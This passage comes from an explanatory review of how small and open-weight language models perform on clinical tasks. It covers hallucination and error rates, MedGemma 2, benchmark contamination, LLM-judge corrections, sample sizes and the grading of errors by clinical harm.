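| Falcon3 | 10B | 0.977 | 0.23 | 1 of 20 |
| Llama-3.1 | 8B | 0.998 | 0.21 | 1 of 20 |
| Meditron3 (medical) | 8B | 0.887 | 0.17 | 2 of 20 |

A purple dinosaur stands out in a discharge letter, so the near-perfect scores show what models can do under very easy conditions. A question about a patient's creatinine is harder because the record may contain dozens of readings, only one of which answers the question. Five of the models never gave a wrong colour, which suggests they did not make one up for the letters without a dinosaur.

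The side effects were much harder to identify. A letter may mention colitis, an inflammation of the bowel, that the treatment did not cause, so finding the word is not enough. A model with an F1 of 0.35 and equal precision and recall would find about a third of the side effects, and about two thirds of those it reported would be wrong. The score weights 12 types of side effect equally, so a few errors on a rare type can lower it considerably.

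The evidence on summaries is weaker. The models summarized 40 discharge letters, and the best scored 0.169 out of 1 on a measure of word overlap with a reference text. No clinician read these summaries. A good summary in different words would also score low, and the researchers rejected word overlap for judging treatment advice because the hospital's notes are terse and full of abbreviations.

Clinicians read the versions of 14 letters that the models wrote for patients. They were dissatisfied with the readability and very dissatisfied with the tone, but rated the accuracy of the diagnoses between neutral and satisfactory. Three clinicians also rated the models' diagnoses and treatment plans for ten neurology cases, and no model reached a satisfactory rating on any criterion.

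### Whether larger models would do better

*"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital* suggests that good summaries probably require more capacity than these models have. The experiment can't confirm this, because the researchers did not test a large model on the same letters. Size did not predict the ranking among the six models tested. The smallest general model was best at lookup, and a model with 14 billion parameters was best at finding side effects.

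One task, however, favored a specialized model. The researchers asked the models to find names, dates, addresses and other personal details in 3,687 documents so that software could remove them. The best of the six scored an F1 of 0.34, while a much smaller language model that the hospital had trained on 3,010 of its own annotated documents scored 0.94. Several of the six scored zero on names but found most of the dates, so they may have had trouble with the instructions or the required format rather than with the text. Meditron3 returned the invented name "John Doe" in every sample.

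Both Meditron3 models in the Swiss tests are medically tuned versions of general models in the table, and each did worse than its base model at lookup, finding side effects and translation. The largest gap was in hallucinations, which clinicians found in 11 translations by Meditron3-Phi4 and two by Phi-4. The researchers traced Meditron3-Phi4's poor translations to its tuning, after which it cut its output off at about 1,000 tokens. They suspect that tuning on medical text also weakened its ability to follow instructions. In the Finnish tests, by contrast, Google's medical models were about as accurate as the general models they build on.

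The translation figures count letters with at least one hallucination, not the share of false claims. The samples are also very small, so even Mistral-Small, which had no hallucinations in 20 letters, could have a true rate of up to about 14%.

### MedGemma 2

None of these hospitals had access to the newest medical model. Google released MedGemma 2, an open-weight model, on 3 December 2026. *Introducing MedGemma 2* (Mohta and Golden, 2026) says developers can use it "to build clinical tools for servers or offline devices." Unlike the first MedGemma, it comes ready to call tools. Google's documentation for the earlier version, *MedGemma*, suggested adding Gemini 2.5 Pro to handle tool calls, which would have meant using a provider's model.

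*Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet* (Faisal, 2026) describes two sizes of the model. The larger is meant for hospital servers and has 25.2 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active per token. The smaller, E4B, can run on laptops and phones without an internet connection. MedGemma 2 can write FHIR searches and database queries to fetch a patient's history, write code to compute medical scores, and cite passages from guidelines.

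Google reports that the small version of MedGemma 2 answers 82.3% of the exam questions in MedQA correctly, compared with 69.1% for its predecessor (Redacción Médica, *MedGemma 2*, 2026). On MedAgentBench, the larger version scores 86.3% with reasoning on, compared with 81.3% for Gemma 4 26B, the general model of the same size. If Google used 300 tasks, as in the original benchmark, the difference is 15 tasks.

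MedAgentBench requires tools and patient records, while MedQA requires neither. However, MedAgentBench supplies the hospital's codes and never carries out the agent's orders, so a high score does not show that the agent would find a local code by itself or recover after a failed write.

When Tzanis and Klontzas tested Gemma 4 26B-A4B, at least 11% of its tool calls contained an invented value, even with reasoning on. Google's figures don't show whether medical training has changed that rate in MedGemma 2, because neither benchmark measures how often the model invents values.

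The phone version of MedGemma 2 is compressed to 4 or 5 gigabytes, and Faisal notes that Google has published no accuracy scores for it. The Finnish results are little help in predicting them, because compression affected two models of the same size differently. At four bits, Gemma-3-4B dropped from 72.6% to 66.9%, while the first MedGemma dropped only from 74.5% to 74.0%. A clinic that wants to use MedGemma 2 offline would have to test the compressed version on its own questions.

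## Why error rates from different studies cannot be compared directly

The Finnish team counted wrong answers, the Swiss team counted translated letters with at least one hallucination, and Google published exam scores. These percentages measure different things, so ranking models by them can give the wrong order. The table lists what the main experiments counted and how.

| Experiment | Error counted | Divided by | Reference | Grader | Models |
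|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues | Hallucinated claim | Claims in one output, averaged over 200 outputs per task | Expert explanation and textbook passages, or the patient's record | LLM judge | 3B, 32B, one large, one of undisclosed size |
| Tzanis and Klontzas | Call with an invented value | All calls the model made | Request and tool specification | Program | Nine, 4B to 74B |
| FHIR-AgentBench, as Knorr and colleagues ran it | Wrong answer | 424 questions | Queries on the hospital's tables | LLM judge | 4B to 744B, two of undisclosed size |
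| MedAgentBench | Failed task | 300 tasks | Expected answer or order | Program | Open-weight and proprietary |
| Zhan and colleagues | Task without safe success | 806 combinations of task and fault | Expected answer and final state of the record | Program | Eight, 4B to 14B |
| MedCTA | Wrong final answer | 107 tasks | Answers that clinicians accepted | Match with an accepted answer | 18, small and flagship |
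| ATHENA-R1 on TreatmentPC | Wrong option | 456 cases | The one suitable drug | Match, after a model converts free text to an option | 8B, compared with GPT-5 |
| Zhong and colleagues' calculators | Wrong result | 1,100 cases | Correct value | Match with the correct value | 8B, compared with larger models |
| Enda and colleagues | Wrong answer | 180 questions, three attempts each | Reference answer | Program | One, 1,027B |
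| Finnish patient records | Wrong answer | 1,664 questions | A specialist's answers | Program | 14, up to 70B |

The same model can have a low error rate per claim and a high error rate per case. If a model gets 10% of its claims wrong and makes 30 claims in each case, 96% of its cases will contain at least one error, assuming the errors are independent (1 − 0.9³⁰). OpenManus hallucinated in 97% of its simulated consultations, while the highest rate per claim for a single model in the work of Jang and colleagues was about 30%. These figures don't show which system hallucinated more, because one counts consultations and the other counts claims.

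Even within one experiment, the denominator can differ between models. Tzanis and Klontzas divide by the number of calls a model made, so a model that often declines to make a call is scored on fewer requests, and possibly easier ones. Their score for fully correct requests uses the same 1,952 complete and out-of-scope requests for every model, but it leaves out the 174 underspecified requests, which are used to measure how often a model fills in a missing value.

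Researchers could solve much of this by publishing raw counts of outputs, claims, calls and errors, so that others could calculate whichever rate they need. Raw counts would not solve the remaining problems, which concern how the tests are designed.

### Size varies together with age and training

*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) compares a smaller and a larger model from each of six providers on medical exam questions. Because the sizes of two of the larger models are undisclosed, Nananukul and Kejriwal tested two more open-weight models. They write that pairing models by provider holds training roughly constant, but the release dates suggest otherwise for some pairs. The last column gives the larger model's lead on multiple-choice questions, in percentage points.

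| Smaller model | Larger model | Released | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 4 Maverick (400B, 17B active) | July 2024, April 2025 | 18.7 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-5.6 Luna (undisclosed) | August 2025, July 2026 | 10.9 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Both August 2025 | 6.1 |
| Ministral 8B | Mistral Large 3 (675B, 41B active) | Both December 2025 | 10.4 |
| MedGemma 4B | MedGemma 27B | Both May 2025 | 6.6 |
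| Qwen 3.5 9B | Qwen 3.5 35B (3B active) | March 2026, February 2026 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (284B, 13B active) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (1,600B, 49B active) | Both April 2026 | 0.0 |

In the pair with the largest gap, GPT-OSS 20B trails a model released nine months later by 10.9 points. It trails GPT-OSS 120B, the larger model in its own family, by only 6.1. The newer model's training probably explains some of this 4.8-point difference, though that model may also be larger than GPT-OSS 120B.

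Reasoning settings can also hide the effect of model size. The larger Qwen model led the smaller one by 1.4 points when only the smaller model ran with reasoning on. With reasoning off for both, the lead grew to 4.3 points.

The scaffolding, meaning the prompt, tools and software around a model, can affect error rates more than any of these differences. *PEN-STACK* (2026), a paper on agents for designing changes to genomes, reports how often models stated values that only a tool could supply, without calling the tool. With a plain prompt, a 1.5-billion-parameter model did so for 97.1% of the values and a 120-billion-parameter model for 100%. A coached prompt lowered the rates to 2.1% and 0%, respectively. Comparing the small model under one prompt with the large model under the other would therefore suggest a large effect of model size, in a direction that depends on which model received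 the coached prompt.

Published scores may also come from a different version of the model. Enda and colleagues list outside evaluations of tool use for their three candidate models, but those evaluations used an API, not the four-bit versions that the hospital would run.

### A fair test of size

A fair test of model size needs models of one family and generation. *CroissantMiner* (2026) used the Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters to extract descriptions of datasets from research papers, with the same protocol and items for all four. The overall score rose with each increase in size, from 0.376 to 0.528. Nearly all the gain came from fields that require long answers. On fields with a constrained format, the 14-billion-parameter model did best, and the 8-billion model did slightly worse than the 4-billion one.

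Even among models from one family, differences in error rates may not be due to size if the rest of the set-up also changes. *HABIT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents' memory, compares five Qwen models but says that its results do not isolate the effect of size. The models that built the memory changed along with the models that answered, and the largest model ran under a revised protocol.

A fair clinical test would keep the following the same for every model:

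- **Settings.** The models would run at the same numerical precision, with reasoning either on for all or off for all.
- **Tools.** They would have the same tools, specifications and software, and developers would spend equal effort adapting the prompt to each model. A single prompt written for the largest model would favour it.
- **Call budget.** Each agent would have the same maximum number of tool calls per question, say 12. Without a limit, one model may do better simply because it searches longer.
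- **Questions.** Every model would answer the same unpublished questions several times.

If each model is allowed the same number of calls, the results show which one uses them better. A hospital may care more about what each model achieves for the same money or waiting time, and a small model could make more calls within either limit. A good study would therefore report results both for an equal number of calls and for equal cost or waiting time.

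Among the clinical agent experiments, the tests of untrained Qwen3 models on FHIR-AgentBench are closest to this design, but they measure correct answers, not hallucinated claims or invented values.

### Questions the models may have seen

Many benchmarks are public, so a model may have met the questions in training. If large models remember more of them, a benchmark will exaggerate their advantage. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested this with 3,076 questions from four public sources. Two were the US medical licensing exam and Indian entrance exams. The others were a set of cases for exam preparation and a set of questions about research abstracts. Each of the 12 paired models worked in three ways:

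1. It answered the multiple-choice question in the usual form.
2. It saw the question without the options and wrote its own answer.
3. It saw only the options and tried to reconstruct the question.

The last two settings leave out the questions about abstracts, whose options are always "yes", "no" and "maybe", and the table gives averages for the remaining 2,576 questions. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the written answers and the reconstructions. A human expert, a veterinarian rather than a physician, agreed with 49 of 50 of its verdicts on answers.

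| | Six smaller models | Six larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with options | 77.2% | 87.3% |
| Correct without options | 44.2% | 57.6% |
| Questions reconstructed | 14.4% | 21.6% |

The larger models reconstructed more questions, which is consistent with their having memorised more. Models correctly answered 88.4% of the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% of the others. Memorisation is not the only possible explanation, because a model can sometimes infer a question from distinctive answer options, and simpler questions are easier both to reconstruct and to answer.

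Several checks suggest that memorization explains little of the larger models' lead. On the questions that each model could not reconstruct, the larger ones still led by 10.1 points, the same lead as on all 2,576 questions. When Nananukul and Kejriwal compared different models' results on the same question, being able to reconstruct the question no longer predicted a right answer. They also gave the models the first half of 180 questions and asked for the rest. The models produced nearly the original wording in 10 of 2,160 attempts when told which dataset the question came from, and 4 of 2,160 when not told. The models could still be familiar with the material without recalling its wording, and a different benchmark could be more contaminated.

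The multiple-choice format was a bigger problem than memory, since removing the options lowered average accuracy from 82.3% to 50.9%. Whether the gap between smaller and larger models also grew depends on how it is measured. The larger models' lead in accuracy rose from 10.1 to 13.4 percentage points, but the smaller models went from making about 1.8 times as many errors as the larger ones to about 1.3 times as many. Studies should therefore publish the rates themselves and not only the gap.

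Faulty answer keys inflate error rates because some correct answers are marked wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 audited 612 of the questions, including all those that every model had missed, and judged the key wrong, ambiguous or disputable for 125 of them. Removing those 125 questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points but hardly changed the ranking.

The surest way to avoid contamination is to use new questions. Researchers can write cases after the models are released, as Braitsch and colleagues did for blood cancer, and hospitals can use their own unpublished records.

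### Mistakes by the judge

An LLM judge makes two kinds of mistake, and both affect the rate it reports. Its sensitivity is the share of hallucinated claims that it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound claims that it passes:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose a judge detects hallucinated claims with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. If 5% of a model's claims are hallucinated, the judge correctly flags 4% of all claims and wrongly flags another 4.75%. The observed rate is therefore 8.75%, and more than half of the flagged claims are not hallucinated. If another model's true rate is 15%, the judge correctly flags 12% of all claims and wrongly flags another 4.25%, so the observed rate is 16.25%. The second model hallucinates three times as often as the first, but its observed rate is less than twice as high.

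If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are known, rearranging the equation gives the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the first model, this is (0.0875 − 0.05) / 0.75, or 5%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which comes from research on screening tests. They define sensitivity for correct answers, so sensitivity and specificity are swapped when the judge is looking for errors. People have to label a sample of the same outputs to estimate the judge's accuracy, and that sample adds uncertainty. In one of their examples, with a less accurate judge than the one above, it took about 200 labelled answers to get a 95% interval narrower than 10 percentage points, regardless of how many answers the judge graded.

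The correction can make a comparison worse if the judge grades one model more accurately than another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this with biology questions on which Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. In the raw verdicts of the judge, Gemma 4 31B, Gemma 3 12B was instead 11.5 points behind. Applying a single correction to both models widened that gap to 21.8 points.

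The judge was much less reliable on Gemma 3's answers than on Qwen's. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.18 for Gemma 3 and 0.53 for Qwen. A different method, which uses human labels for each model separately, correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but by 13.7 points, nearly three times the true figure. When a judge is this poor, Fiedler advises drawing a weaker conclusion instead of looking for a better formula.

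Jang and colleagues used the same judge model, but had it compare claims with a reference text. They reported agreement and kappa, but not the sensitivity and specificity that the correction needs. The judge found contradictions in only 4.2% of GPT-5.4-mini's exam claims, so it can hardly have wrongly flagged much more than 4% of that model's sound claims. It may still have missed many real contradictions, or been less accurate for the other three models. To find out, people would have to label a sample of claims from each model without knowing which model wrote them.

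### Too few questions

A difference between two models may also be due to which questions happened to be in the test. If one model answers n questions and another answers n different ones, and their error rates are p₁ and p₂, the 95% margin around the difference is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

If two models each answer 200 questions and have error rates of 15% and 20%, the margin of error on the difference is 7.4 percentage points, so the true difference could be anything from 2.4 points in favour of the second model to 12.4 in favour of the first. A study would need about 900 questions per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points. Many of the experiments above are much smaller, including MedCTA with 107 tasks and PhysicianBench with 100.

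Testing both models on the same questions usually reduces the number of questions needed, because models tend to fail on the same hard ones. Suppose that on 200 shared questions, both models are wrong on 12%, only the first on 3%, and only the second on 8%. The error rates are again 15% and 20%, but the margin of error on the difference shrinks to 4.5 points, and about 340 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Only questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help to separate the models. The two error rates don't show how many of these there are, so researchers need to publish results for each question.

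Counting claims overstates the amount of independent evidence in a test, because one misreading of the notes can make several claims in the same output wrong. Jang and colleagues accounted for this by resampling whole items when they calculated their intervals. The 424 questions that Knorr and colleagues used may not be independent either, because FHIR-AgentBench builds its questions from only 80 templates.

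The models' randomness also adds error. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), a study of tool-using agents in general, found that two runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, even when every tool worked. If a study runs each model only once per question, repeating the study could rank a different model first. Running each question several times shows how much the results vary, but it does not replace testing more questions.

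### Small differences over many calls

A small difference in accuracy per tool call can become a large difference over a whole task. If an agent handles each call correctly 97% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets through ten calls without an error 74% of the time (0.97¹⁰). At 91% per call, the figure is 39%, so a gap of 6 points per call becomes a gap of 35 points over ten calls. A PhysicianBench task takes 27 calls on average, and the same two agents would get through that many without an error 44% and 8% of the time.

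Errors accumulate over the calls in a task, which is one reason why the error rates of Tzanis and Klontzas, who scored only the first call, look low next to the failure rates for whole tasks. An agent would need to get about 99% of calls right to complete 90% of ten-call tasks without an error.

Errors are rarely independent, however, so the calculation is not a forecast. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes on 90% of its tasks but gets 30% of its calls wrong on the rest. It would still get 97% of all calls right, but it would complete about 90% of its tasks without an error, rather than the calculated 74%. GPT-5.5's successes on PhysicianBench were similarly concentrated in certain tasks.

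An agent can also recover from an error if it notices one. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, agents treated a failure as a problem in 91.3% of trials where the tool returned an explicit error, but in 58.8% of trials where it returned a plausible wrong value. They reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong.

Because of these effects, nobody can reliably convert a per-call error rate into a per-task rate. Studies need to measure both, and to report how many calls each task took and how often the agent corrected itself.

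### Equal rates, unequal harm

None of the rates so far reflects how dangerous an error is. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, proposed grading errors by the harm they could cause, using methods from the safety assessment of medical devices. Clinicians first mark each error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when nobody corrects it, and otherwise as minor. They then rate each major error in two ways:

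- **Likelihood** has five levels, from very low (under 1%) to very high (over 90%), based on how often such errors occur across the notes in an experiment.
- **Consequence** also has five levels: minor, significant, considerable, major and catastrophic. The level depends on the severity of the injury and on whether it affects one patient or several. The death of one patient counts as major and the deaths of several as catastrophic.

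A grid combines the two into a level of risk. The word "major" has different meanings in the two steps. Counting patients matters for software that many people share. For example, the faulty hydrocortisone calculator could deserve a higher rating than the same wrong dose in a single note.

Asgari and colleagues tried the method on 450 notes that GPT-4 had written from recorded practice consultations. Two doctors checked each note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. The doctors found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) and found that the notes omitted 1,712 of 49,590 consultation sentences (3.45%). They rated 44% of the hallucinations and 16.7% of the omissions as major.

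The hallucination and omission rates cannot be compared directly, because hallucinations were counted per sentence of the note and omissions per sentence of the consultation, which has far more sentences. Per note, omissions were about nine times as common as hallucinations. A hallucination was more likely to be major, but there were still 286 major omissions and 84 major hallucinations, so a hospital that measured only hallucinations would have missed most of the major errors.

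The ranking of two prompts can depend on which errors are counted. In a set of 25 notes, one prompt led to one major hallucination and ten major omissions. Another led to two major hallucinations and no major omissions. The first prompt ranks higher if only hallucinations are counted, but it has 11 major errors in total against 2 for the second. These are small numbers from a single model, and the team worked for Tortus AI, whose product used some of the early prompts.

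The share of major errors also varied with the kind of hallucination in *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, which describes a Japanese hospital that used the major and minor grades. Five of six fabrications were major, compared with five of 12 errors that mixed up the context. With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance, but it is a reason not to assume that two models with equal error rates make equally serious mistakes.

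A higher hallucination rate does not always mean proportionally more danger. *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for English-language patient-facing acute pancreatitis information* compares five models on 24 answers each. DeepSeek-V3.2 hallucinated in nine answers and Gemini 3.1 Pro in one, but clinicians saw a safety risk in four of DeepSeek's answers and one of Gemini's, and rated every risk as low.

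*RxScribe Bench* (2026), which tests how well models read Indian prescriptions, offers a simple way to report severity. It counts invented drugs, invented clinical values and invented administrative details separately, and divides each count by the number of valid runs. Agents that write to patient records would need similar categories for their actions, such as orders for the wrong patient, duplicate orders, missing orders and harmless formatting errors.
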